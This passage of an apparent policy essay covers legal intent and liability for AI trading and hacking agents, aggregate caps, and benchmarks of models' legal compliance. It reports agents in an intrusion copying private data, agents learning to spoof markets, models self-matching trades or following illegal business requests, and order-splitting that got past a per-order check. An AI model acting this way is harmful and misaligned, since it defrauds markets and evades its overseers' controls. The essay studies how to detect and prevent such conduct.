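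The Act's exemption for research is a difficulty for the Commission. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these tests at all. The exemption for testing applies to models that a company has not yet put on the market. That describes OpenAI's research model, which drove most of the intrusion, better than it describes GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling. The Commission's best argument may therefore concern the smaller part of the incident, in which agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied private data into a public dataset.

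## Whether an AI agent can have the required intent

Most of the officials pursuing OpenAI have chosen laws that don't require anyone to have intended the break-in. A US regulator that suspects an AI agent of spoofing has less choice, because spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order. Suppose again that an agent has 50,000 shares to sell and learns to place and withdraw bids without the developer or the seller noticing. A court could look for intent only in the people around the agent, attribute intent to the agent, or combine what several people or agents each knew. Congress could also drop the intent requirement and judge the conduct by an objective standard.

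### Looking only for a human's intent

The approach closest to current law treats the agent as a tool. A person's intent may show in the agent's design, as with Coscia's decoy program, or in an instruction, as with the shop owner who wanted no cash report. It may also show in a decision to keep the agent running after someone notices what it does. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, compares this with the doctrine of innocent agency, under which a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is guilty of it.

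The best argument for this approach is that it punishes only people who chose to do wrong, using inferences that courts already know how to make. Ashton describes a contract dispute in which it worked well, *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a data failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 made trades at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them and argued that they rested on a mistake. B2C2's programmer had set the price nine months earlier, in case the market had no data. The court asked whether the programmer had known that only someone making a mistake would accept that price. Quoine could not show that the programmer had known this, so its argument failed.

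Examining the programmer's state of mind made sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input, and the price was in the code. A learning agent, however, develops its tactics after the programmer has finished writing the code. If nobody intended those tactics, this approach finds no intent. It also gives developers a reason not to examine the withdrawn bids, because those who never do are safer than those who do, unless they already suspected what was happening. Prosecutors cannot easily charge the developer as an accessory either. Ashton points out that an accessory is guilty only if somebody else commits the crime, and in law an AI agent cannot commit one.

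### What the agent would have done otherwise

To ascribe intent to the agent, a court would need a definition that doesn't depend on a human mind. The main formal definitions rest on a counterfactual test: an agent that chose action A intended outcome O if it would have chosen differently had A not led to O. Let Γ(M) be the agent's choice in situation M, and let M* be the same situation except that O will happen whatever the agent does. The agent intended O if:

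Γ(M) = A, but Γ(M*) ≠ A

The reasoning is that an agent that acts only to bring something about has no reason to act if it will happen anyway.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, express the test in terms of expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probability. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The agent intended to affect O if, for some alternative action B:

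EU(A) ≤ EU(B, with O as A would have made it)

In other words, once the agent no longer has to act to get O, some alternative is at least as good as A.

Suppose the selling agent's bids raise its proceeds by $300 but have an expected cost of $50, because somebody may fill one before the agent withdraws it. The volume of messages also slows the exchange's data feed, which doesn't affect the agent's profit.

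| Situation | Gain with the bids | Gain without the bids |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | $250 | $0 |
| Price will rise anyway | $250 | $300 |
| Data feed will slow anyway | $250 | $0 |

The agent intended the price rise, because it would do better without the bids if the price were going to rise anyway. The slow data feed was a side effect, since the bids would still be worth placing even if the feed were going to slow without them.

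An agent can also have several reasons for one action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man, Louis, who plants a bomb because he would gain equally from each of two deaths. He would plant it for either death alone, so he would still act if one were already guaranteed, and under a test of one outcome at a time he would count as intending neither. They therefore identify the smallest set of outcomes that, if all guaranteed, would remove the reason to act, and count every outcome in the set as intended.

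In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the last step of this definition, which picks out the best result the agent thinks possible, even if the agent cannot influence it. For example, a video app's algorithm might score best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. On the older definition, the algorithm intends people to watch only in that case. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only when the agent's choice affects it.

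Ward and colleagues also offer a version of the test that needs no access to the agent's goals: an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued when the user said "apple". They proved that this version agrees with the utility-based one if the agent always finds the best action, however the situation changes, and chooses it over the alternative only for a definite gain. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

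### Means and side effects

The price rise in the table is a means, since the agent gains only higher proceeds from it. The law treats such means as intended. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. He still intended to corrupt a public official, because his plan required it.

The counterfactual test does not count a foreseen side effect as intended. Suppose someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on it. Under the test, he did not intend to kill the passengers, because he would have planted the bomb even if they were certain to die anyway. English law can still treat the deaths as intended. Ashton calls this oblique intent and compares it to knowledge, the second of the four states of mind in the *Model Penal Code*. On his definition, a side effect is obliquely intended if the actor is almost certain that it will follow from the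 action, or from the action and the result he is aiming at. The second condition covers an unreliable bomb, where the deaths may be unlikely overall but are almost certain if the plan succeeds. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds this category to the counterfactual definitions.

Spoofing requires more than foresight, since a trader acting in good faith may expect to cancel most of an order. A foreseen side effect could be enough under an anti-fraud rule that accepts recklessness.

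Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad for this purpose. It requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that the action could cause it and aimed at it. But the aim can be implicit, and an agent has an implicit aim whenever some other available action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by saying that courts do the same when they infer a person's aim from the evidence. Taken literally, the definition would mean that the agent directly intended the slow data feed, because it could have refrained from bidding. It would also mean that every trader who foresees cancelling an order intends to cancel it.

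### Three agents that cancel orders

The first agent is a market maker that has bought more shares than it wants and cancels its bids to avoid buying more. If a simulation guarantees any price movement the bids might cause, whether or not the agent places them, the agent still places them because it earns the spread when somebody fills them. It therefore did not intend to move the price. If the simulation instead guarantees that the agent's holdings will not grow, the agent has no reason to cancel, so it intended the cancellations to lower its risk.

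Cartea and colleagues found in their calculations that some market makers have mixed reasons for placing an order. Suppose a large bid costs $2 and brings an expected $3 from being filled and another $3 from tilting the order book. The market maker would place the bid for either benefit alone. It would have no reason to bid only if both benefits were guaranteed without the bid, so it intended both. This is still weak evidence of spoofing, since the market maker was happy to have the order filled.

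Like the agent Byrd trained, the second agent maximises profit by placing bids that make money only if other traders react. It fits the table above. A version of this agent that adapts to its situation would stop bidding if the price were going to rise anyway, so the price rise is an intended means to profit.

But many agents stop learning before anyone deploys them, and such an agent might keep bidding out of habit. Ward and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent trained in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin. An investigator should therefore also retrain a copy of the trading agent in a market where the price rises anyway. If the copy never learns to place the bids, the original agent learned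 to place them because of how traders reacted. This is evidence about what the developer could have discovered, but it does not prove that the deployed agent had an aim.

Spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order, which is separate from an intent to move the price. Ashton's definition of ulterior intent covers plans to do something later, such as cancelling an order. When the agent places the bid, it must foresee a situation in which it would intentionally cancel, and be committed to cancelling if that situation arises. An agent with fixed responses is committed in this sense, but so is an honest market maker that will cancel if the price moves. A better test is to simulate a seller who fills every bid before the agent can withdraw it. The market maker would keep bidding, but a profit-maximiser that adapts would stop, because each bid would leave it with more of the shares it is trying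 to sell.

The third agent is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Just before placing several large bids, it writes that they should push the price up. If the model is buying shares, this is an unwelcome side effect, because a higher price raises its costs. If it is selling, raising the price may be its plan. An investigator can test this by rerunning the model in a market where the price will rise anyway and checking whether it still places the bids.

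The test's result can depend on how the investigator changes the situation. In another demonstration by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as that the added sentence made clear what the instructions were for. Similarly, a trading model told that others will ignore its bids may stop because the wording suggests possible manipulation. It is safer to change the market data the model receives and leave its instructions alone.

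### Whether the law should ascribe intent to agents

The best argument for ascribing intent to an AI agent is that the law already ascribes intent without finding it in any one person's mind, as when it convicts corporations. The evidence of intent can also be better for an agent than for a person. Ashton quotes an English judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. A developer can put an agent back in the same market with one fact changed and see whether it acts differently, which nobody can do with a human trader.

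In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal rule. They would not make the system a legal person. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay separate legal status from attribution, so a court could assign the system's conduct to a developer, deployer or user without giving the system any rights.

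The strongest objection to treating an agent's aim as intent is that a finding of intent normally identifies someone who deserves blame, and that aim does not show that any person does. The seller of the 50,000 shares lawfully asked for a good price. If a court attributed the agent's intent to the seller, it would convict the seller on the basis of a purpose the seller never had.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, avoid this by treating an agent's goal-directed behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A strong tendency to place false bids would prompt questions about who chose the reward, who tested the agent and who saw the results. This is the most defensible use of the formal definitions, but it still depends on a human's state of mind, so it does not solve the problem when nobody had the required intent.

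Whether an agent meets these definitions also depends on how an expert models the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If the model treats the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who diverted the trolley intended only the collision. If it treats them as one event, that person intended the death. In a fraud trial, the prosecution's expert could say that the bids created a false impression, which raised the price. The defence's expert could describe the false impression and the higher price as two separate effects of the bids. The agent intended to deceive under the prosecution's model but not under the defence's, even though both experts accept the same trading records.

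A general score for intentional behaviour would not settle such a dispute. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and averaging the ratings. They say nobody has yet validated the method and that systems might game it. The score could help a firm decide how closely to supervise an agent. It could not show why the agent cancelled a particular order, since an agent with a high score can cancel for honest reasons.

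### Judging conduct by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose requiring reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use an AI program wherever a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human. A court would then not need to find an actual intent. For the 50,000 shares, it would ask whether a reasonable developer would have tested the agent for false bids and limited them.

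Their best argument is that tests of what a person actually thought protect liberty, and an AI program has no liberty to protect. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid lawful and valuable conduct. Ayres and Balkin cite the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Counterman v. Colorado*, which requires prosecutors in online-threat cases to prove that the speaker understood the fear he was causing. They also argue that no one should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

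A bill that two US senators introduced in December 2023 would have replaced scienter with strict liability for violations of securities law, unless the person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. A developer might still argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen the exact way an agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law and personal injuries, argues that excusing developers because the harm came about in a new or obscure way would misallocate responsibility.

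The strongest objection to replacing intent with an objective standard is that some conduct is wrongful only because of its intent. Reasonable care not to damage someone's computer is easy to understand, but reasonable care not to cancel orders makes little sense, so a legislature would first have to define the harm to avoid. An objective standard is therefore a better substitute for intent in computer crime than in spoofing or structuring. Even in computer crime, it suits compensation and civil fines better than prison, because imprisoning people under it would punish carelessness as if it were purpose. Ayres and Balkin's two worked examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money.

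They also propose presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Ashton explains that a 1961 ruling in English law created a similar rule for people, treating the natural consequences of an act as intended, but the law soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. For trading agents, the presumption would blur the line between spoofing and market making, since both foreseeably involve many cancellations.

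### Adding up what each one knew

Sometimes the necessary knowledge is split among several people. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he gave a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received all the cash at once. The bank filed no reports until after a grand jury subpoena. McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted at trial, but the jury convicted the bank. The First Circuit upheld the conviction on all 31 counts in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987).

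The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so one employee's knowledge of the withdrawals could be combined with another's knowledge of the reporting rule. The best argument for this doctrine is that a firm decides how to divide its work and should not benefit from keeping its staff ignorant. Halabi (2023) quotes a federal ruling from 1974 that a corporation "cannot plead innocence" on the grounds that no single employee had all the information.

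The doctrine fits the startup founder's agents well. If a court treated the research agent's files as the firm's knowledge, it would find that the firm knew the sales figures behind its forecasts were unreliable. A firm can also search its agents' files more easily than its employees' memories.

The main objection to the collective knowledge doctrine is that adding up innocent facts can create a guilty mind that nobody had. The D.C. Circuit rejected the doctrine under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). According to Crowell's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), the court objected to proving scienter by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". The objection is stronger for AI agents because a language model may contain information about thousands of laws. If everything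 in the model counted as the firm's knowledge, almost no firm could claim ignorance of anything.

Combining what several agents know also does not establish purpose. One agent may have data showing that bids raise the price, and another may have a schedule for cancelling them, but these facts do not show that anyone placed the bids in order to cancel them. LexPlug's summary of *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* gives a second way to prove that a corporation acted willfully, which is to show its "flagrant organizational indifference" to its legal duties. This standard concerns the firm's conduct as a whole and could apply to a firm that ignored warnings about its agents. But such indifference is still closer to recklessness than to the purpose that the structuring law requires.

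### A planner and its workers

Suppose a planning agent has the 50,000 shares to sell and directs three workers, none of which has information about the others. One places bids, another sells, and the third cancels the bids after each sale. If the price were going to rise anyway, each worker would still follow its instructions, so none of them intended the rise. But the planner would stop ordering the bids, which means it did intend the rise. It also arranged the cancellations before the first bid, which is good evidence of an intent to cancel under the functional approach. There is no need to combine the workers' knowledge, because the planner has information about the whole scheme and uses the workers much as a person uses innocent helpers.

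A human would still have to be legally responsible. Mukherjee and Chang describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent then sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, so the first agent's intent is weak evidence of the user's. It would be stronger evidence of a developer's intent if the developer had seen the agent do this before.

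The case is harder without a planner. Suppose a developer trains the three workers together and rewards them for the team's profit. Each learns one part of the tactic, and none has a record of the whole tactic. The test may detect no intent to raise the price in any individual worker but may detect it in the team, because a team retrained in a market where the price rises anyway might not learn to place the bids.

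Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem, in which fishermen together destroy a fish stock. Each can say that the others would have overfished anyway, so each deserves little blame, yet the group could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. Testing the team as a whole for intent seems better than adding up what its members know, because it is a direct test for a joint purpose. But the result depends on which agents the investigator counts as a team. It is reasonable to count three worker agents that one firm trained for a shared reward, but not three agents that belong to strangers and happen to trade in the same market.

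### What the evidence can prove

Logs are most useful for proving what an agent did and what information it had. They can show that cancellations came just after sales, or that a warning reached the agent before it acted. They cannot always show which of two reasons explains an action, as with the market maker whose large bids serve two purposes. Inspecting the agent's internals does not always help either. A Q-learning program's table could show that false bids were valuable without showing why, because it contains no prediction of what other traders will do.

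The reasoning a model writes down doesn't always give the real reason for its actions. Some of the models that Tran and Yu tested in 2026 wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. If a model writes about pushing the price up, investigators would therefore still need to test whether that sentence led to the bids. They could delete it, let the model continue from that point and see whether it still places the bids. If it does, the sentence probably wasn't what led to them, though the model may have had the same aim without writing it down. The absence of an incriminating sentence is even weaker evidence of what the model intended.

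Counterfactual reruns provide the most direct evidence of what an agent's behaviour depends on. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so one rerun is not enough. Suppose a model places the large bids in 80 of 100 ordinary runs. If it also places them in 78 of 100 runs where the price will rise anyway, there is little sign that it was trying to raise the price. If it places them in only five of those runs, that is strong evidence that it was trying to raise the price, provided nothing else changed.

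The accuracy of such a test depends on how closely the simulated market and the copy of the agent match the originals. An updated model may behave differently from the one that traded, so the investigator needs the original version, its instructions and the data it received. The developer, which may also be the defendant, usually holds all three.

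## Keeping the combined effect of many actions below a line

Testing an agent for intent helps only after something has gone wrong. To prevent harm, a developer can put controls between the agent and the outside world. The simplest is a per-action check, which judges each action separately and blocks any that breaks a rule. It can stop an agent from logging in with someone else's password, but it is much less useful when many small actions add up to a large total.

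*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) showed in a simulated market how splitting an order can get it past a per-order size check. About 10 lots (standard trading units) were normally available at the best price, and the check rejected any order for more than twice that amount. It would block an order for 60 lots but accept six 10-lot orders at the same price, which put the same total in the order book. A scripted trader split its orders this way in 40 simulated sessions, and the check made no difference to its results. Alerts for single large orders and for orders spread over several prices never went off, but an alert that added the orders together went off in every session.

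The remedy is an aggregate cap, which limits the combined total of many actions. The cap in TradeGauntlet rejects any new order that would bring the trader's open orders on the same side of the book above 20 lots, so a third order for 10 lots fails if the first two are still open. With the cap in place, the scripted trader went from an average profit to an average loss, though the size of that effect depends on how strongly the simulated prices reacted to orders.

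### Keeping one running total

Capping one trader's orders is fairly easy because the exchange already records their size. Other kinds of harm are harder to cap. Suppose a security company uses AI agents to test thousands of websites that belong to a large retailer. The retailer has agreed to the tests, but they sometimes crash a site, and the security company breaches its contract if total downtime across all the sites exceeds 1,000 minutes in a month.

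The company first needs to estimate how much each test will add to the total. For example, past tests might have caused half a minute of downtime on average. If tests of payment pages cause more crashes than tests of help pages, the estimate for payment pages should be higher.

The company then needs one running total of downtime for all the agents that work for it, including any that those agents start. If ten agents each had a separate limit of 1,000 minutes, they could cause 10,000 minutes of downtime while each stayed within its own limit. Each agent should add its estimated downtime to the total before it acts. Otherwise, two agents could check the total at the same moment, find room for one more test and both run one. After each test, the system can replace the estimate with the measured downtime.

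The total must also cover the right period, which is a month under this contract, one business day for US cash reports, and a year for losses under the US hacking statute.

Because the estimates will sometimes be wrong, the company should reserve part of the 1,000 minutes as a margin for error. The agents should stop, or ask a person for permission to continue, before they use that margin, because tests already under way can still crash sites after the agents stop. That person should see the running total, because the next test will look harmless on its own.

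### How large a margin to keep

A developer can also build the limit into what the agent learns to do. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping its total cost within a budget, d:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E means the average over many possible runs. Here the cost is downtime and d is 1,000 minutes. This version limits only the average. Agents that caused no downtime in half of all months and 2,000 minutes in the other half would satisfy it, yet the company would break its contract every second month. If a single crossing matters, the developer should limit the chance of one:

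maximise E[total reward], subject to P(total cost > d) ≤ 1%

The number of tests this permits depends on how much the downtime varies. Suppose one test in 65 crashes a site for 32.5 minutes and the rest do nothing. Downtime then averages 0.5 minutes per test, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. A limit of 1,000 minutes on the expected total alone would allow 2,000 tests, but the actual total would then have a roughly even chance of exceeding 1,000 minutes.

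To find the number for a 1% chance, the company can treat the total as following a normal distribution, or bell curve. Such a total has a 1% chance of exceeding its average by more than 2.326 standard deviations. If the errors are independent, so that one crash makes another no more likely, the standard deviation for n tests is 4√n. The company therefore needs:

0.5n + 2.326 × 4√n ≤ 1,000

The largest whole number that satisfies this is 1,323.

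But agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes. If the model overestimates how much traffic a certain type of server can handle, every agent that tests such a server may crash it. Suppose the correlation between the errors in any two tests is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The condition becomes:

0.5n + 2.326 × 4√(n(1 + 0.1(n − 1))) ≤ 1,000

Now the company can run only 286 tests.

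| Limit and assumption | Tests allowed | Expected downtime | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only | 2,000 | 1,000 minutes | None |
| 1% chance, independent errors | 1,323 | 662 minutes | 338 minutes |
| 1% chance, errors correlated at 0.1 | 286 | 143 minutes | 857 minutes |

This weak correlation makes a large difference because shared errors don't cancel out, while independent errors partly do. Quadrupling the number of tests only doubles the standard deviation if the tests are independent, but nearly quadruples it with this correlation. If the company assumed independence and ran 1,323 tests, its chance of breaking the contract would be about 42%, not 1%. Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes.

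The 286-minute margin assumes that the company launches all its tests without learning any results. Measuring downtime promptly can help more than improving the forecast, because the margin then has to cover only the tests whose results are still missing. For a batch of 50 tests with the same correlation, a margin of about 185 minutes is enough to keep the risk to 1%, so the company could keep launching batches until measured downtime reached about 815 minutes.

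These calculations are only as accurate as the correlation estimate, and a shared mistake may be absent from past data. The normal approximation also slightly underestimates the risk when a few large crashes cause all the downtime.

### When a running total does not help

The threshold for an armed attack has no number attached, so the designer of a cyber-defence agent that keeps a running total would have to count something else, such as the servers it disables. That count could be a very poor measure of harm. A cap of 100 servers a day might have let the agent that guarded State A's power grid wipe the hospital's servers, yet stopped an agent that restarted 101 office print servers for a minute each. Some harm also appears too late to count, such as bankruptcies weeks after a payments outage.

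A designer therefore still needs a separate check for any single action that could do severe harm. If the system cannot estimate an action's harm even roughly, it should ask a person before the agent acts. This will slow the agent down, but adding up guesses would give the designer false confidence in the total.

A cap is even less useful when the threshold depends on purpose. A single order can be spoofing, so no total is low enough to be safe, and an honest market maker may cancel thousands of orders. For cash deposits, a cap just below the reporting limit could itself be evidence of evasion. To comply with rules like these, a developer has to influence how the agent chooses its actions, for example by penalising suspicious sequences during training, as Byrd did, or by telling the agent to obey the law.

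### What gates and reminders did in TradeGauntlet

Nandi and colleagues gave language models legitimate trading tasks to compare outside controls with an instruction. They ran 1,680 sessions, each representing 12 minutes of trading, with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own open orders and the reasons for any rejected orders, and it replied with new orders. The model's task was to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions and to act as a market maker in the other half.

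Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered alerts only by trading with themselves, when a new order matched one the same model had already placed. These trades add to the recorded volume without changing who owns the shares. The alerts did not measure intent, so the trades may have been mistakes.

With no controls and no reminder, Sonnet matched its own orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct, it did so in 2 of 30. Haiku matched its own orders in 3 of 240 sessions without controls. The researchers also tested gates, which checked each order before it reached the market and rejected any that would trade with the model's own orders, so self-matches fell to zero for both models.

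The gate that included the aggregate cap reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading, the number of lots it both bought and sold, by about 15%. The cap caused little of this reduction. Of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke a rule on how many prices a trader could quote at once, 16 would have matched the trader's own orders, and only 9 exceeded the cap. A firm that blamed the cap for the lost trades might remove the wrong control.

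The reminder had no detectable effect on how much Sonnet traded. It reduced Haiku's two-sided trading by about a fifth, with no detectable benefit, since Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder. Even a one-sentence reminder can therefore have a downside, so a firm should test it on the model it plans to use.

How much an aggregate cap restricts honest trading depends on where the firm sets it. Nandi and colleagues tested two levels on programs they had written to trade honestly. A cap of twice the quantity normally available at the best price barely affected programs that bought a large holding in small pieces. When they halved the cap, one of these programs completed about 20 percentage points less of its purchase, and two larger market makers could hardly trade.

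The absence of alerts under the gates is weak evidence about the models' own behaviour. The alert for combined orders required at least three times the normal quantity, but the cap limited the total to twice the normal quantity, so the alert could never go off. Nandi and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the cap is below the alert's threshold. The gates also made self-matches impossible, so their absence is weak evidence too. The rejected orders are better evidence, because they show that Sonnet attempted 16 self-matches with the gate in place. A firm that deletes its rejected orders loses this information.

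Alerts also don't catch everything. A search program found order patterns that evaded the simulator's conduct rules. A trained detector caught all of these patterns in testing, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker. The language-model results come from only two models and one wording of the reminder, so they are a better guide to what a firm should measure than to what it should expect to find.

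### Whether agents follow legal instructions

The reminder in TradeGauntlet was brief. Other researchers have given models detailed legal instructions, with mixed results.

In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 600 innocent requests in six areas, including data protection, copyright and competition. Each request had a lawful and an unlawful solution. Qwen3 14B acted lawfully least often, 38.1% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, 55.3% of the time. The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the other models, the relevant EU legislation and told it to comply, which made a negligible difference. All seven models are now old. The researchers also had to discard about 70% of the trials in one category because the model never used the necessary tool.

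The effect was larger in a newer test, LARA. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (Aithos Foundation, 2026) describes ten scenarios in which a model works for a simulated European business. In one, an executive asks the model to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. In another, a customer-service agent is told to sell a more expensive package and has a chance to exploit an elderly customer's confusion. A panel of AI judges decided whether the model broke the EU's AI Act or its data-protection law.

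Without legal instructions, the models complied in 31% of runs on average. The foundation then told them which jurisdiction they were in and instructed them to follow EU law. It also supplied the text of the law and examples of the exact breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%.

Readers objected that in LARA the business itself asks for the illegal act. The test therefore measures which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, and gives little evidence of whether it would break the law unprompted. This is a fair criticism of the title. But one reader replied that the conflict is realistic, since a company's legal department might write the general instructions while its marketing department writes the specific task. A model given the law and examples of the breach has enough information to object. On this view, the 44% is a poor result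 even though the models did not choose the illegal aims themselves.

Instructions worked much better in a test where nobody asked for anything illegal. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on choosing pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the pictures were in the public domain and half belonged to a commercial library. They looked much alike, but a model could open each file's description to tell them apart. On the website task, Gemini 3 Pro chose a copyrighted picture in 39.6% of runs when the request did not mention copyright, and in 10.0% when it told the model to respect intellectual property.

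People without legal training who did the same tasks chose copyrighted pictures about 36% of the time without a reminder, much like the better models, but between 0% and 6.6% of the time with one. No model did as well as the reminded people. Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations by three models and found that in about 45, the model had never opened the file descriptions. A reminder can correct this sort of oversight because the model needs only one check to find the lawful option. LARA posed a different kind of difficulty because the model had to refuse part of its task.

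All three tests score individual choices, such as whether a model picked a copyrighted image. None measures whether an agent can keep a total below a threshold, alone or with other agents. An agent that reliably refuses individual illegal acts could still contribute to a violation made up of a thousand lawful-looking ones, because it may have no record of the others.

### Law-following AI

The models in these tests got their legal instructions from whoever was using them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. Such an agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law. Language models can already read laws and reason about them to some extent, so developers would not have to translate each statute into code, as earlier writers had assumed they would. The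 agent could also look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

One objection is that an AI agent has no law to follow, because the law imposes duties on persons and an agent is not a person. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, accepts that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to follow it, and discusses two replies.

One way to judge an agent's action is to ask whether it would have been illegal if a human had taken it, as Kolt and colleagues suggest. This requires no new legal category. People already reason this way about the King of England, who may be immune from prosecution but whose actions they can still call lawful or unlawful. But the comparison is harder to make when an agent does things that no human can, such as copying itself or dealing with hundreds of people at once. The standard also cannot cover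 a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break one.

O'Keefe prefers the second reply, changing the law to give agents their own duties. O'Keefe and colleagues would make an agent a "legal actor", with duties but no rights, so it would not become a legal person. They compare an agent to a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. Requiring such a knife to retract its blade would seem reasonable. The agent's developers and users would still have duties of their own.

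Actual duties would help with combined effects if legislatures also decided when several copies of a model count as one actor. O'Keefe lists this question among the doctrines that courts may need to develop. If 400 copies working for one company were one actor, their harms would clearly be added together, but the copies would still need a shared record to track the total.

The objection is less serious for a developer than it sounds, because the developer can train an agent to refuse fraud whether or not the agent has a legal duty to refuse. The duty matters more when a court decides whether the agent's conduct was unlawful, and then who should pay for it.

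A harder objection is that many rules apply only if the actor had a particular state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several replies, including that courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning. Their most practical reply is to have the agent avoid the forbidden act regardless of its state of mind. For example, an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property cannot commit a deceptive business practice.

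Forbidding an act outright works when the act is harmful whatever the actor intends. It works less well for spoofing, because lawful market makers also have to cancel orders. A developer could forbid a narrower pattern, such as withdrawing large bids after each sale, but the agent would then have to give up some lawful trades.

### Agents that belong to different owners

A company can keep a running total of its own agents' actions, and perhaps train them to refuse illegal acts, but it cannot see what its competitors' agents are about to do. Suppose 200 funds use agents built on similar models. When bad news arrives, each agent sells an amount that would be safe on its own, but together they cause a crash, even though every fund has stayed below its own cap and none has broken the law on manipulation.

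In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told members of parliament that the Bank would test whether AI agents trading in markets tend to herd, which could make a wave of selling worse (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to simulate markets and find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

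In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets might need "circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the simulations to explore, not as a formal proposal. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and doubted that a human could realistically approve every action an agent takes. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

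Exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. They respond directly to the combined effect, so nobody has to add up the actions of 200 funds, prove that they coordinated or discover what any agent intended. But a circuit breaker acts only after prices have fallen, and it stops honest traders along with faulty agents. Traders who expect a pause may also rush to sell before it starts.

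A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would avoid some of this disruption, but the exchange would have to know which orders came from agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Stopping the agents could also make a crash worse if they were the main buyers. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that these agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, collude, and amplify price swings.

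The committee's November assessment found that agents could strain markets even if each one worked as intended, but judged that important financial functions still made limited use of them. In a survey that the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of the firms that completed the full survey had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Regulators therefore still have some time to test a market-wide stop in simulations before they have to rely on one.

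## Who answers when the line is crossed

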